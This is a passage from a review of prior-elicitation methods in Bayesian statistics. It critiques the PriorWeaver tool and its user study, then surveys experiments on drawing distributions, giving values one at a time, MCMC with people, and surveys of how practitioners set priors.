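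One argument for building data is that summaries such as quantiles become harder to communicate as the number of variables grows, while Pitcan points out that examples remain natural to supply. Casement and Kahle's 2018 tool also used examples, but its charts showed only one variable, and the expert could only choose between charts.

### Building the dataset

The user starts by uploading her model. In the example that Xiao and colleagues use, a social scientist wants to explain income by age and years of education:

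income = α × age + β × education + σ

Here σ stands for the random variation between people with the same age and education. The program reads the variable names from the model and opens three kinds of empty chart.

Each variable has a histogram. Clicking in a bin adds one value, so a click between 30 and 40 on the age histogram creates a person in their thirties whose education and income are not yet set. Each pair of variables has a scatterplot. The user can mark a rectangle in it, and the program generates points inside. The third chart is a parallel coordinates plot, which has one vertical axis per variable and draws each person as a line that crosses every axis at that person's value. The user can mark ranges on several axes at once, such as ages 50 to 60, little education and a moderate income, and the program generates people who meet all the conditions and have a value for every variable.

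Many users begin with the histograms and end up with ages, education levels and incomes that are not linked to individual people. To link these values, the user marks ranges on the axes of the parallel coordinates plot. The program finds as many matches as it can between the unfinished rows and previews them as dashed lines, which the user can accept. All the charts show the same dataset, so a change in one immediately appears in the others.

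In the example, the first priors predict some negative incomes and too many very high ones. The social scientist doesn't have to work out which parameter caused these predictions. She adds older people with little education but positive incomes, and middle-aged people with a lot of education but moderate incomes.

### From rows to priors

To compute the priors, PriorWeaver first drops every row with a missing value. It then draws 50 of the remaining rows at random with replacement and fits the model to them, repeating this until it has 100 estimates of each parameter. Finally, it fits a smooth distribution to each parameter's estimates by maximum likelihood and uses these distributions as the priors.

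This kind of resampling is called bootstrapping, and statisticians normally use it to find out how much an estimate would change if they collected their data again. Xiao and colleagues use it because fitting the model once would give a single number for each parameter, with no measure of its uncertainty.

The program then runs a prior predictive check. It draws 100 values of each predictor from the user's dataset and ten sets of parameter values from the priors, then simulates 100 outcomes for each set. The user sees ten faint curves and their average, which she can compare with the histogram of outcomes she built.

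### Fifty observations for everyone

Xiao and colleagues do not examine how the width of these priors relates to what the user knows, but a short calculation shows that there is hardly any relation. Suppose the only unknown is the average weight of a gym's members, and the user has built members with a mean weight of 70 kg and a standard deviation of 15 kg. The mean of 50 rows drawn from this dataset varies between resamples with a standard deviation of

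15/√50 ≈ 2.1 kg

The prior is therefore centred on 70 kg with a standard deviation of about 2.1 kg, however sure she is. Its effective sample size is 15²/2.1², or 50, the number of rows in each resample. The table compares this prior with what three users who built the same dataset might believe. The last two columns show how much weight the prior carries after the researcher has weighed 20 real members.

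| Standard deviation of her belief about the average | Observations her knowledge is worth | Weight her prior should have | Weight of PriorWeaver's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 225 | 92% | 71% |
| 2.1 kg | 50 | 71% | 71% |
| 6 kg | 6 | 24% | 71% |

If the 20 real members average 80 kg, the third user should conclude that the gym's average is about 78 kg, but with PriorWeaver's prior she would conclude that it is about 73 kg. The error matters most in small studies, and Xiao and colleagues give such studies as one of the main reasons for using Bayesian methods.

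Entering more rows does not help. One participant thought that "the number of points can represent the 'weight' of relationships in the model." The number of points does affect the weight of one pattern relative to another, since adding tall, heavy people makes the slope for height steeper. But if the user copied every row ten times, the program would still draw 50 rows from the same mixture, and the prior would stay the same.

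She could widen the prior by making the imaginary members more varied. But for the prior to have a standard deviation of 6 kg, their weights would need a standard deviation of 42 kg, and the model would then predict that much variation among real members too. PriorWeaver derives her uncertainty about the average only from the variation between members.

The predictive check would not reveal the problem either. Predicted weights have a standard deviation of 15.1 kg with the 2.1 kg prior and would have one of 16.2 kg with the third user's real belief, a difference few people would notice on a chart. She would be more likely to notice the problem from the ten faint curves, because their centres would typically lie 2.6 kg from 70 under the computed prior and 6.2 kg from it under her own. But even if she noticed that the curves were too close together, she would have no control for spreading them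 out.

The method also has no way to record that the user doesn't know something. Because the program drops incomplete rows, someone who knows how weight depends on height but not on exercise must still give every member some hours of exercise. Suppose she assigns them at random, with a standard deviation of 2 hours, and weights vary by 12 kg around the model's predictions. In a model with a constant term, the prior for the effect of exercise is then centred near zero with a standard deviation of

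12/(2 × √50) ≈ 0.85 kg per hour

She would appear to be 95 per cent sure that an extra hour of exercise a week goes with a difference of less than 1.7 kg, even though she has no opinion on the matter. One participant had beliefs about only some of the variables and found it hard to specify relationships between all of them.

An obvious fix is to let the user choose the size of the resamples, since drawing M rows gives a prior worth about M observations. Polson and Sokolov leave this choice to the expert. In a simulated trial of a skin treatment with 300 patients, they added ten imaginary patients on placebo and ten on the highest dose, and the resulting intervals for the response rates were only 3 to 6 per cent narrower than with a flat prior. They also describe catalytic priors, in which a simpler model generates the imaginary data and a separate number reduces the weight of those data.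 With either method, someone must decide how many observations the user's knowledge is worth, which is the number users had to enter in Casement and Kahle's first tool. Xiao and colleagues suggest that future versions could let users attach a degree of confidence to each part of what they express.

### Lost correlations

A second problem arises when the model has several coefficients, because PriorWeaver fits a separate distribution to each one. Suppose the model for weight has the same form as the one for income, with no constant term:

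weight = α × height + β × exercise + σ

The imaginary members have an average height of 172 cm (standard deviation 9 cm) and exercise for an average of 5 hours a week (standard deviation 2 hours). Height and exercise are unrelated, and σ is 12 kg. Resampling 50 rows gives estimates of α with a standard deviation of 0.026 kg per centimetre and estimates of β with a standard deviation of 0.84 kg per hour. The correlation between the estimates is −0.93, because when the estimate of α is too high, the estimate of β has to be too low to fit the same weights.

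For people of average height who exercise for 5 hours, the two errors nearly cancel, and the model's prediction of their average weight has a standard deviation of 1.7 kg. If the program draws α and β independently from their priors, the errors no longer cancel, and the standard deviation rises to 6.2 kg. The prior is still worth 50 observations for each coefficient alone, but fewer than four for the average weight of these people. Adding a constant term to the model would raise the standard deviation to about 46 kg, and the predictive check would show absurd weights that the user could not remove by adding data, however much they added.

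This is easy to fix. Each resample already produces a pair of estimates, so drawing whole pairs would preserve the correlation. Xiao and colleagues mention priors that include correlations as a possible extension.

The predictive check also draws each predictor independently, so it loses any correlation between them. Suppose a user believes that study time and class attendance have a correlation of 0.6. Differences in study time and in attendance each produce a standard deviation of 6 points in exam scores, and everything else produces one of 5 points. The scores in her own dataset then have a standard deviation of 11.8 points, but the check would show her 9.8, even if the priors were right. She might conclude that the priors were wrong and change rows that were fine. Here too, Xiao and colleagues suggest that a later version could draw whole rows.

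### Seventeen people and two tools

Xiao and colleagues recruited 17 people for the experiment through local universities. Most were students, and 14 worked in human–computer interaction, computer science or data science. All were familiar with linear models, but none had done a Bayesian analysis.

Each participant used both tools, after a tutorial on each, on two different problems. One problem was to predict college students' exam scores from their weekly hours of study and their class attendance. The other was to predict gym members' weight from their height and weekly hours of exercise. The researchers varied which tool came first and which problem went with it, so that practice or an easier problem would not favour either tool. They balanced these conditions across 16 participants. The seventeenth had taken part in a pilot, and the researchers kept the results as additional data.

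The comparison tool used the roulette method. Participants sketched a histogram for each parameter, chose one of several smooth distributions that the program fitted to the sketch, and ran a prior predictive check. In both tools, they could revise their priors as often as they liked and stopped when they were satisfied.

Afterwards they rated each tool on a five-point scale. Xiao and colleagues compared the ratings with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between each person's two ratings by size and checks whether the ranks of the differences in one direction add up to more than chance would explain. The table gives the results reported in their text, all of which favour PriorWeaver. The last column shows the two-sided p-value that each Z statistic implies under the normal approximation.

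| What participants rated | Z | Printed p-value | p-value implied by Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts match my knowledge | −2.280 | < 0.01 | 0.023 |
| Comfort in expressing knowledge | −2.866 | < 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Clarity in expressing knowledge | −2.684 | < 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Ease of expressing knowledge | 3.022 | < 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Final priors match my knowledge | −2.397 | < 0.05 | 0.017 |
| Helpfulness | −3.169 | < 0.01 | 0.002 |
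| Confidence in using the tool | −2.939 | < 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Cumbersome to use | −2.359 | < 0.05 | 0.018 |
| Willingness to use Bayesian analysis | −2.676 | < 0.01 | 0.007 |

In the first row, a Z of −2.280 implies a p-value of 0.023, or 0.011 for a one-sided test, so either the Z or the printed "< 0.01" is wrong. The positive sign for ease of expression is probably also an error, since that result is in the same direction as the others.

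Neither mistake changes the conclusion. Xiao and colleagues say they used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which raises p-values to allow for the number of tests. Their questionnaire had 18 items. In the least favourable case, where the other nine items all had larger p-values, correcting for all 18 would raise the largest p-value in the table to 0.045. All nine differences would still be significant at the 5 per cent level, though none at the 1 per cent level.

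Z does not measure the size of the preference. If all 17 people had rated PriorWeaver higher than the other tool by the same amount, Z would be about 4.1 in absolute value whether that amount was one point or four. The results are good evidence that most participants preferred PriorWeaver, but weaker evidence about how much better they found it.

### Guesses and conversions

The interviews help to explain the ratings. Fifteen of the 17 participants struggled to express what they knew when they had to draw parameters, even though they had all worked with linear models before and were familiar with regression coefficients. One described "a gap between what I knew and what I need to express."

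Ten participants guessed a distribution, drew it, looked at the predictions, and changed the drawing until the predictions looked acceptable. The other seven started from beliefs about data and converted them into parameters, four in their heads and three on paper. One of them reasoned that a student who studied the maximum number of hours and attended every class should score 100, and concluded that both coefficients should be around 0.5. With attendance measured in per cent and no constant term, coefficients of 0.5 give that student a score of 100 only if the maximum is 100 hours of study a week.

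These seven people did by hand what a predictive tool does by computer. This is probably the experiment's best support for asking about data, because it shows what people with some statistical training do when a tool asks them only about parameters.

With PriorWeaver, 14 participants began by shaping the histograms, and the other three began with examples of whole people. Most then moved between approaches. Ten valued being able to see and build relationships between variables, but four found those relationships hard to specify. Four said the parallel coordinates plot and its functions made PriorWeaver more tedious and initially harder to learn than the comparison tool.

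Participants also found the predictive check more useful in PriorWeaver. In the parameter tool, ten participants could see that the predictions were wrong but not what to change. Someone whose model predicted scores above 100 knew this was a mistake but had no idea which histogram to redraw. In PriorWeaver, participants could respond to a wrong prediction by changing the data. When the predicted average was too low, for instance, one participant gave high scores to some hardworking students with poor attendance.

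Participants spent about the same amount of time on the task with either tool, but they went through more rounds of revision with the parameter tool. Xiao and colleagues interpret the extra rounds as trial and error, which fits the interviews.

### First and final predictions

Xiao and colleagues also compared the predictions from participants' first and last priors. With PriorWeaver, the first predictions were already close to the final ones, and the final ones looked more sensible than those from the parameter tool. Most predicted exam scores lay between 20 and 100, and most predicted weights between 40 and 150 kg. They compared the curves by eye and reported no measure of the distance between them.

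Some of this advantage follows from the way the tool works. A user who never enters a weight above 150 kg will seldom see one predicted, because the program fits the model to the weights she entered. In the parameter tool, a participant can draw two slopes and discover only afterwards that together they imply people who weigh 300 kg. Preventing such accidents is useful, and may be what a beginner needs most. But sensible predictions depend mainly on where the priors are centred and how much individuals vary, so they are weak evidence that each prior is as wide as the user's uncertainty.

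Close agreement between first and final predictions is similarly ambiguous. Participants may have expressed their beliefs well at the first attempt, or they may have seen no reason to continue because the first chart looked enough like their own histogram.

### What the comparison isolates

The same people used both tools, so differences in ability or in interest in statistics can't explain the results. Both tools also included a predictive check, so PriorWeaver did not do better simply because it gave feedback.

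However, the two tools differ in more than whether users describe data or parameters. PriorWeaver's users gave examples, while users of the parameter tool drew probabilities. PriorWeaver also showed relationships between variables in linked charts, whereas the parameter tool treated each coefficient separately. Some of PriorWeaver's lead may therefore come from its charts rather than from having users describe data. A parameter tool that showed how the predicted line moves as the user changes a slope might have reduced the guessing.

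Participants also worked without a facilitator. In a SHELF session, a trained person would have explained what a coefficient means and challenged implausible answers, so the result applies only to parameter-based elicitation using software alone. The researchers had no agreed standard to follow. *Towards Visualization-Supported Uncertainty Elicitation* (2025) observes that research on visual analysis tools has not yet developed good practices for designing or evaluating such interfaces.

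Nearly everybody has an opinion on the subjects of the two tasks, so all the participants could work on the same problems. But it is unclear how well the tool would serve a specialist. An engineer who knows her subject through published coefficients might find inventing rows of data a hindrance. Some specialists could not use the tool at all, because it handles only continuous variables. It cannot compare treated with untreated patients, or elicit the probability that a patient responds.

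Xiao and colleagues also had no independent record of what participants believed. Comparing the priors with real exam results would test accuracy instead of validity. Even that would be difficult with the public dataset behind the exam task, because *Students Performance Factors* (Masuhay, 2026) describes what appears to be the same data, covering 6,607 students, as synthetic.

The evidence that PriorWeaver's priors match people's beliefs is therefore the participants' own ratings of the match, made after they saw predicted scores and weights. If two people built identical datasets, one from years of working in a gym and the other from a vague impression, they would receive nearly the same prior. Both could honestly report that it matched their knowledge, because the chart would look right to both.

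## Experiments on drawing, sampling and choosing

PriorWeaver differed from the comparison tool in several ways, so the experiment could not show which difference people liked. Other researchers have tested some of the components separately: drawing a distribution, giving possible values one at a time, predicting new results, and choosing between two pictures. Several of these researchers first taught participants something with a known right answer so they could measure accuracy directly.

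### Drawing a distribution or stating its statistics

In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) recruited 619 adults online and showed each one 100 whole numbers between 1 and 10, one every 0.6 seconds. The numbers stood for ping-pong balls drawn from a very large bag. Participants then imagined that someone put the balls back and drew another 100.

One group built a histogram of the new draw by placing 100 virtual balls in ten columns, one column for each value. A second group imagined the new balls lined up from smallest to largest and stated the values of the 1st, 11th, 26th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 100th. The program can calculate these seven values from a histogram, so the two groups' answers can be compared directly. Other groups gave the mean of the new draw, or a range for a single new ball. The right answer was always that the new balls would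 look like the old ones.

| Measure | Drawing | Stating |
|---|---|---|
| Values exactly right | 49% | 26% |
| Values wrong by 3 or more | 11% | 33% |
| Average error | 0.94 | 2.09 |
| Average change when the same numbers came in a different order | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Share of balls inside the average "80 per cent" range | 82% | 48 to 65% |

(The last figure for stating includes the group that gave a range for one ball.)

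Many people in the second group seem to have misunderstood the task. About 60 per cent of them gave values that decreased at some point, although the balls were supposed to run from smallest to largest. When Goldstein and Rothschild dropped these people, the average error was still 26 per cent larger than in the drawing group. This comparison favours stating, because it leaves out the people who misunderstood the question in the second group but keeps everyone in the drawing group. With these people dropped, drawing has no advantage if the answers are averaged over many people. But a prior usually comes from one expert or a handful, so the individual errors matter more.

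The 82 per cent is also encouraging, since people's ranges are usually too narrow, but it doesn't establish that drawing reduces overconfidence in general. In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2023) argue that methodological confounds affect the earlier research suggesting that it does.

The experiment also does not show whether the drawing group benefited from the picture, the easier question, or both. The question asked how many of the 100 balls would be 1s, how many would be 2s, and so on. A group that typed those ten counts into boxes would have separated the two effects. The results support combining questions about frequencies with a graphical display, as Hartmann and colleagues do when they let experts place chips over ranges of outcomes.

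These results do not show that a program can derive a good prior from the drawing. Both groups described future data, and nobody computed a prior from their answers. A histogram of balls shows how much the balls differ, not how sure the participant is about the bag. The numbers in one set had a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.54. Uncertainty about the bag's average should then have a standard deviation of about 0.49 for someone who had seen only ten balls, and about 0.15 for someone who had seen 100. Yet their ideal predictions for a new ball would have standard deviations of 1.61 and 1.55, which look the same on a hand-made histogram. Every participant saw 100 balls, so the experiment could not have detected differences in the strength of people's beliefs even if the drawings had reflected them.

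Two further groups looked at pictures of distributions and picked the one they had seen. Experts do something similar in Casement and Kahle's 2018 tool, so these results would have been the most relevant to it, but Goldstein and Rothschild set those groups aside for a different study.

### Which display to draw on

In *Imagining Replications*, Hullman, Kay and colleagues (2017) built 12 drawing tools and asked 80 people to copy a normal curve using six tools each. The curve stayed on the screen, so the task tested only how easily people could enter a shape, not their memory or beliefs. Participants rated their satisfaction 20 points higher on a 100-point scale with tools for drawing a smooth curve than with tools for placing balls. The smooth tools may also have been more accurate, but the data were compatible with no difference. The researchers did not find that 50 or 100 balls gave more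 accurate copies than 20, which is encouraging for roulette tools that use only a few chips.

The choice of tool can still affect people's answers. *Different Methods Elicit Different Belief Distributions* (Hu and Simmons, 2024) compared two popular graphical methods in ten studies with 14,553 participants. In the Distribution Builder, the ancestor of Goldstein and Rothschild's tool, people build up columns of markers. In the other method, they set a slider for each column. The Distribution Builder generally produced more accurate distributions. Both methods show a histogram on a screen, so recommending "graphical" methods in general is too broad.

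Jelle van Lenthe tried a more unusual display. In *A blueprint of ELI* (1993), van Lenthe describes a program that stores an expert's belief as a probability distribution but shows her scores instead of probabilities. The scores come from a proper scoring rule, which is a way of rewarding forecasts so that people can expect to do best by reporting exactly what they believe. One such rule, the quadratic rule, gives a forecast with density f the score

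2f(x) − ∫ f(t)² dt

if the true value turns out to be x. Suppose an expert spreads her probability evenly over a range 10 units wide. Then f is 0.1 inside the range, and she scores 0.1 if the truth lies inside it and −0.1 if it lies outside. If she doubles the width, she can gain or lose only half as much, but she is less likely to lose. An expert who sees these numbers can think about her uncertainty as a bet, without being told what a density is.

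In 1994 van Lenthe published an experiment with 192 subjects on the effect of showing people scores in advance. The experiment was about the display, so it cannot show whether experts should describe data or parameters. In 1993 van Lenthe wrote that researchers did not agree on which elicitation technique was best, and Goldstein and Rothschild thought this was still true two decades later.

### Giving values one at a time

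Some people may not have a whole distribution in mind, only a few values that seem plausible. Kim, Walls and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization*, therefore designed a method in which people give five possible values of a proportion, one at a time, and rate their confidence in each from 0 to 100. The method resembles the examples and plausibilities that Pitcan studied. In one version people clicked on a grid of icons, and in another they typed a number. Kim and colleagues compared both with a drawing tool, in which people place 100 balls in bins 5 percentage points wide, and with a pair of questions asking for the most likely value and the probability that the proportion falls in a range around it.

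The 800 participants, recruited online, first gave their prior for one of two proportions. Half estimated the proportion of women in the technology industry who feel that mental health often affects their work, and the other half estimated the proportion of residents of assisted-living centres who have dementia. All participants then saw survey results and stated their belief again. Their true initial beliefs were unknown, so Kim and colleagues judged each method by consistency. They used Bayes' rule to calculate what each person should have believed after seeing the data, given their stated prior, and measured how far this was from the person's second answer.

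No method gave consistently smaller distances. The clicking and typing versions differ in little except the display, so comparing them is the clearest test of whether the picture helped, and it gives no reason to think it did. However, distance is a blunt measure, because a large one can mean that the method recorded the prior or the later belief badly, or that the person did not follow Bayes' rule.

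The stated priors contained real information, since a model that used each person's own prior predicted later beliefs much better than one that gave everyone a flat prior. More than 85 per cent of the people who gave five values produced a usable distribution, so lay people can state a prior this way without training in probability.

The results for the widths were different. Kim and colleagues used the change in each person's stated belief to calculate how many observations the survey seemed to be worth to that person. The median was 41 for a survey of 158 people and 52 for a survey of 750,000. When the researchers switched the sizes of the two surveys, the pattern still depended on size rather than subject, so people were reacting to large samples as if they were small.

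The drawing tool may have added to the problem. Of the 200 people who used it, 110 drew their final belief as a roughly symmetrical heap covering more than three bins. An even spread over four bins centred on 40 per cent is equivalent to only about 71 observations, and someone who has just seen 750,000 should put every ball in one or two bins. Participants may have felt that a distribution should look like a hill. O'Hagan saw the same temptation in people using the roulette method.

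These results cast doubt on methods that rely on experts saying how imaginary data would change their minds. In an earlier study with 50 people, Kim and colleagues looked at how far participants' most likely value moved after they saw the survey of 158. It moved too far towards the data for 22 people, not far enough for 17, and away from the data for nine. Winkler's method of hypothetical future samples would have produced priors that were too weak for the first group, priors that were too strong for the second, and a negative number of observations for the third.

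Showing people sampling variation helped somewhat. In a third study, some participants saw the survey result as an animation, in which each frame showed a result that might have come from another sample of the same size. The median worth of the survey of 158 rose from 97 to 166, close to the correct figure. That of the survey of 750,000 rose from 216 to 734, which is still about a thousand times too small. These increases suggest that simulated datasets can teach people something about chance that they do not learn from a single chart.

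All of these people gave values of a parameter. Kim and colleagues point out that they could have made the elicitation predictive by asking instead how many women in a sample of a given size would say yes, but they did not try this.

### Drawing the results of repeated experiments

In their main experiment, Hullman and colleagues did ask some people for predictions. The 362 participants, again recruited online, read about a fictional study in which a stimulant changed the activity of 40 rats. Some then drew the distribution of average changes they would expect if the study were repeated many times. Others learned formulas for this distribution, and a third group only retyped the study's statistics. Everyone then saw the correct distribution, displayed as either 20 balls or a smooth curve.

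Participants later read about a second study, on the productivity of eight software engineers, and drew the results they expected if it were repeated. The drawings of those who had made a prediction for the rats were about 27 per cent closer to the right answer, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (plausible range 3 to 47 per cent). Learning the formulas did not reliably help.

People who had seen balls were better at redrawing the rats' distribution from memory, and around a fifth of them reproduced it perfectly. But for the engineers, people using balls did about 40 per cent worse than people using curves. Hullman and colleagues suspect that some had memorised a shape without understanding that each ball stood for 5 per cent of the repetitions. Counting correct drawings in a memory task can therefore overstate how well people understand what they are drawing.

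The errors in the second task matter more for elicitation than the comparison itself. Someone who has read about one study of N engineers is unsure of the true average effect, with a variance of about σ²/N. The average in a repetition will also vary by chance, with another σ²/N. The right prediction therefore has a variance of

σ²/N + σ²/N = 2σ²/N

(Hullman and colleagues used a slightly wider version, which allows for uncertainty about σ.) But participants who had practised by drawing tended to make their distributions too narrow, as if only one of the two sources existed.

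Suppose an expert makes this mistake, and her prediction has a variance of σ²/N. To find her prior, the analyst subtracts the sampling variance, which is also σ²/N, and this leaves zero. He would conclude that she is certain of the true average, although all she knows comes from eight engineers.

The training may have encouraged this error. The correct distribution that participants saw for the rats assumed that the true average was known, so it was narrower than the best prediction from the study's published results. People who compared their drawing with it may have learned to draw too narrowly. A better exercise for experts would show the wider distribution and explain where the extra width comes from, but that would mean teaching them some of the statistics that predictive tools are meant to let them avoid.

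### Choices that form a chain

In the phoropter method, the expert gives odds and the program then decides at random whether to move. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (Sanborn and Griffiths, 2008) describes an earlier method that needs no odds. (Markov chain Monte Carlo is the family of methods that includes the Metropolis algorithm.) Participants see two objects and choose one. The computer then proposes a variation on the chosen object, and they choose between those two.

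This works if a person chooses the new object x′ over the current object x with probability

p(x′)/(p(x′) + p(x))

where p is the distribution in her mind. If p is three times as high at A as at B, she moves from A to B a quarter of the time and from B to A three quarters of the time, so the chain settles into the same proportions as under the Metropolis rule. The person's own inconsistency replaces the random number generator. If she always picked the more likely object, the chain would climb to the peak and stay there.

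To test the method, Sanborn and Griffiths taught people to distinguish farmed fish from ocean fish. Ocean fish were equally likely to have any height between 2.63 and 5.76 cm. The heights of farmed fish followed a normal distribution with a mean of either 3.66 or 4.72 cm and a standard deviation of either 1.3 or 3.1 mm, which made four groups of participants. Each participant began with 120 training trials, guessing where a fish came from and then hearing the answer. Participants then completed blocks of choices, with more training between blocks. In each choice, they saw two fish and said which came from the farm.

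Three chains started from different heights. Each ran for about 80 choices, and the researchers discarded the first 20. They recruited 50 people and analysed data from 40. Of the ten people they excluded, eight had chains that never crossed, which suggested that the chains had not converged.

The method recovered the means well, but its standard deviations tended to be too large. With 240 choices per person, it only just detected the difference between the narrow and wide groups, even though one distribution was 2.4 times as wide as the other. If these had been priors for the same quantity, the narrower one would have been equivalent to nearly six times as many observations as the wider one. Sanborn and Griffiths report a t statistic of 2.01 with 38 degrees of freedom, which is significant in their one-sided test but would narrowly miss the 5 per cent level in a two-sided one.

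Sanborn and Griffiths suggest two reasons for the excess width. People may see heights imprecisely, which adds variation, or they may choose less decisively than the formula assumes, which has the same effect as understating odds in the phoropter method. Indecision that was the same for everyone would widen all the distributions by the same factor, so an analyst could remove the excess with a single correction. Imprecise perception, however, would widen the narrow distributions proportionally more.

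Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010), in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, add that motivated people can also choose more decisively than the formula predicts, which would make the distribution too narrow. Their first experiment compared three wordings of the question, with 12 people each. Depending on the wording, participants said which fish belonged to the farm, which was the better example of a farm fish, or which was more likely to have come from the farm. In theory, all three wordings produce the same chain. The researchers conclude that the method recovers distributions people have been trained on.

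The fish experiments are the best evidence that a series of simple choices can reveal a distribution, but the phoropter method seeks a different kind of distribution. Each fish is an observation, so the chain shows which heights people expect from the farm. Its width reflects how much the fish vary, not how unsure someone is of a parameter. Participants did not have to consider a parameter behind the fish they saw.

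Making a long series of choices is also tiresome. *Uncovering Category Representations with Linked MCMC with People* (2020) calls such experiments long and repetitive, and describes a version in which each participant makes a short run of choices and the researchers combine the runs into one chain. The results were almost the same as with full-length runs. This could be useful for a panel of experts who broadly agree, but it would not show a hospital what one specialist thinks, because the combined chain mixes the beliefs of everyone who contributed.

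### Two comparisons of elicitation methods

Robert Winkler's 1967 study came closer than any of these to comparing questions about data with questions about parameters. But two of his four methods asked directly about the distribution of the success probability, and the two that used data also ended in estimates of that probability. His subjects also answered from beliefs that nobody could check, so if two methods produced different priors for the same person, at least one of them had to be wrong, but there was no way to tell which from the difference. Goldstein and Rothschild mention his study among those with this problem, which was their reason for controlling what participants saw.

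Johnson and colleagues (2010) ran the 12-subject experiment that Mikkola and colleagues cite in support of the roulette method. A study this small can show that a method is workable and its results reasonably stable, but not that placing chips is better than giving quartiles, or that either is better than predicting data.

| Experiment | What varied | What people described |
|---|---|---|
| Winkler | Kind of question | A parameter, with imaginary data in two methods |
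| van Lenthe, 1994 | Display | Uncertain quantities |
| Sanborn and Griffiths | The distribution that people learned | Data |
| Johnson and colleagues | Neither display nor question | Uncertain quantities |
| Goldstein and Rothschild | Display and kind of question | Data |
| Hullman and colleagues | Display and training | Data |
| Kim and colleagues | Display and kind of question | A parameter |

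### The missing test

None of the seven experiments taught people about a known process and then compared priors derived from their predictions with priors they stated directly. Such a test would not be hard to design. Participants could watch the results of 20 or 100 patients, 30 per cent of whom recover. With a flat starting prior, Bayes' rule gives Beta(7, 15) after 20 patients and Beta(31, 71) after 100, so researchers would know what centre and strength each participant's prior should have.

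Half of the participants in each group would describe the recovery rate, and the other half would predict how many of the next 50 patients will recover. Within each half, some would place chips and others would give quartiles, so that the effect of the display can be separated from the effect of the question. The average prior should be 4.6 times as strong after 100 patients as after 20. A tool that recorded only people's best guesses would give a ratio of about 1. With 50 people in each of the eight conditions, the experiment would need 400 participants, fewer than Goldstein and Rothschild recruited.

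Predictions are at a disadvantage in this comparison because the same percentage error distorts the prior more. A participant who reasons perfectly has a standard deviation for the recovery rate of 9.7 percentage points after seeing 20 patients and 4.5 points, less than half as much, after 100. For the number recovering among the next 50 patients, the standard deviations are 5.8 and 4.0 patients. These are closer together because chance variation in how many of the 50 recover contributes to both. If someone who has seen 100 patients overstates the standard deviation of the recovery rate by 10 per cent, her prior is worth 84 observations instead of 102. If she makes the same error in predicting the next 50 patients, it is worth only 61. People would therefore have to be considerably better at predicting data than at describing parameters for the predictive tool to produce the better prior.

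The case for predictive tools is probably weak for a recovery rate, which most people understand. It is stronger for regression slopes, so a second task should show people individual cases, such as students with their hours of study, attendance and exam scores. One group would build a dataset and another would draw the slopes. The researchers could then fit the model to the cases people had seen and compare both sets of priors with the result, including the correlation between the slopes. Participants might not learn everything from the training, but the comparison would still be valid because this would affect both groups alike.

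Mikkola and colleagues explain that such tests are rare because experiments with users require skills that most statisticians lack, and because a realistic trial would need highly qualified experts to work with unfamiliar software on models that can take weeks or months to build. A laboratory test with lay participants avoids most of these difficulties, but it tests beliefs that are only minutes old. Goldstein and Rothschild expect both drawing and stating to become less accurate as memories fade, possibly at different rates. Researchers could easily check whether the tool that was better on the first day is still better a month later by inviting the same participants back without showing them the data again.

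## Surveys, interviews and field applications

People who set priors for their own work have habits that laboratory participants lack, as well as opinions about what a prior should be. In *Prior Setting in Practice*, Sarma and Kay (2020) surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom knew Bayesian statistics well, then interviewed nine of them. Teams in ecology, business and medicine have also reported the results of eliciting priors from specialists.

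### One experiment, three displays

Everyone in the survey set priors for the same experiment, which tested whether an expansive or a constrictive body posture affects how much risk people take. The people in the experiment pump up a virtual balloon by pressing a button, up to 128 times. Each pump earns them a point, but the balloon can burst at any time. In 22 earlier studies, the average number of pumps ranged from about 25 to 44. The model for the expected number of pumps, λ, was

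log(λ) = α + β × condition

where the condition is 0 for the constrictive posture and 1 for the expansive one. So e^α is the expected number of pumps in the constrictive posture, and e^β is the ratio between the two postures.

For each parameter, participants chose a normal distribution or a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails, and adjusted its centre and scale. Each participant saw the result in one of three displays. The first showed the prior for the parameter on the log scale. The second showed the prior converted into pumps or, for β, into a ratio. The third was a prior predictive check, which showed the distribution of pumps in each of 20 simulated experiments.

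The priors varied a lot within each group, but Sarma and Kay saw no substantial difference between the groups. With about 17 people per display, only a large difference would have stood out.

Some of the variation came from disagreement about what a prior is for. About half of the participants tried to set a weakly informative prior, which deliberately contains less information than the analyst has and only rules out absurd values. Validity is the wrong standard for such a prior because it is not meant to match the analyst's beliefs. Participants also disagreed widely about what "weakly informative" means in practice. The 26 who wanted such a prior for β used the whole range of scales the interface allowed, from 0.2 to 1. The table shows what three of these scales imply for a normal prior centred on zero.

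| Scale of the prior for β | Central 95 per cent of the ratio | Chance that one posture at least triples the pumps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 to 1.48 | Practically zero |
| 0.5 | 0.38 to 2.66 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.14 to 7.10 | 27% |

Some of those who chose a scale of 1 may have thought such effects possible, and others may have misread the log scale. Sarma and Kay acknowledge that they cannot tell from the survey which explanation applies.

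### Matching the centre, the interval or the mass

Most participants combined three strategies. In centrality matching, they put the centre of the prior on a value they expected. In interval matching, they chose a range and adjusted the scale until the prior covered it. For example, to put 95 per cent of the prior for the constrictive posture between 16 and 64 pumps, someone would take the logarithms, 2.77 and 4.16, and set the centre to 3.47 and the scale to 0.35. In visual probability mass allocation, a rougher strategy, they looked at the curve and judged how much of it lay beyond some value, such as the limit of 128 pumps.

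Interviewees relied on centres and intervals when they saw the familiar bell curve on the log scale, but mostly judged the probability mass by eye when they saw pumps or simulated experiments, where the curves were lopsided.

People who judge simulated data by eye can choose a prior that allows values they meant to exclude. One survey participant who used the simulated experiments wanted to exclude values above 128, but chose a normal prior for α with a centre of 3.52 and a scale of 0.89, which gives a 6.7 per cent probability that the expected number of pumps exceeds 128. For the constrictive posture, only one or two of 20 simulated experiments would show such a value on average, and about a quarter of sets of 20 would show none. So few simulations can reveal gross mistakes but are a poor guide for setting the tails of a prior. Even so, 15 of the 22 people who wanted a weakly informative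 prior for α kept the predicted probability of impossible values below 5 per cent.

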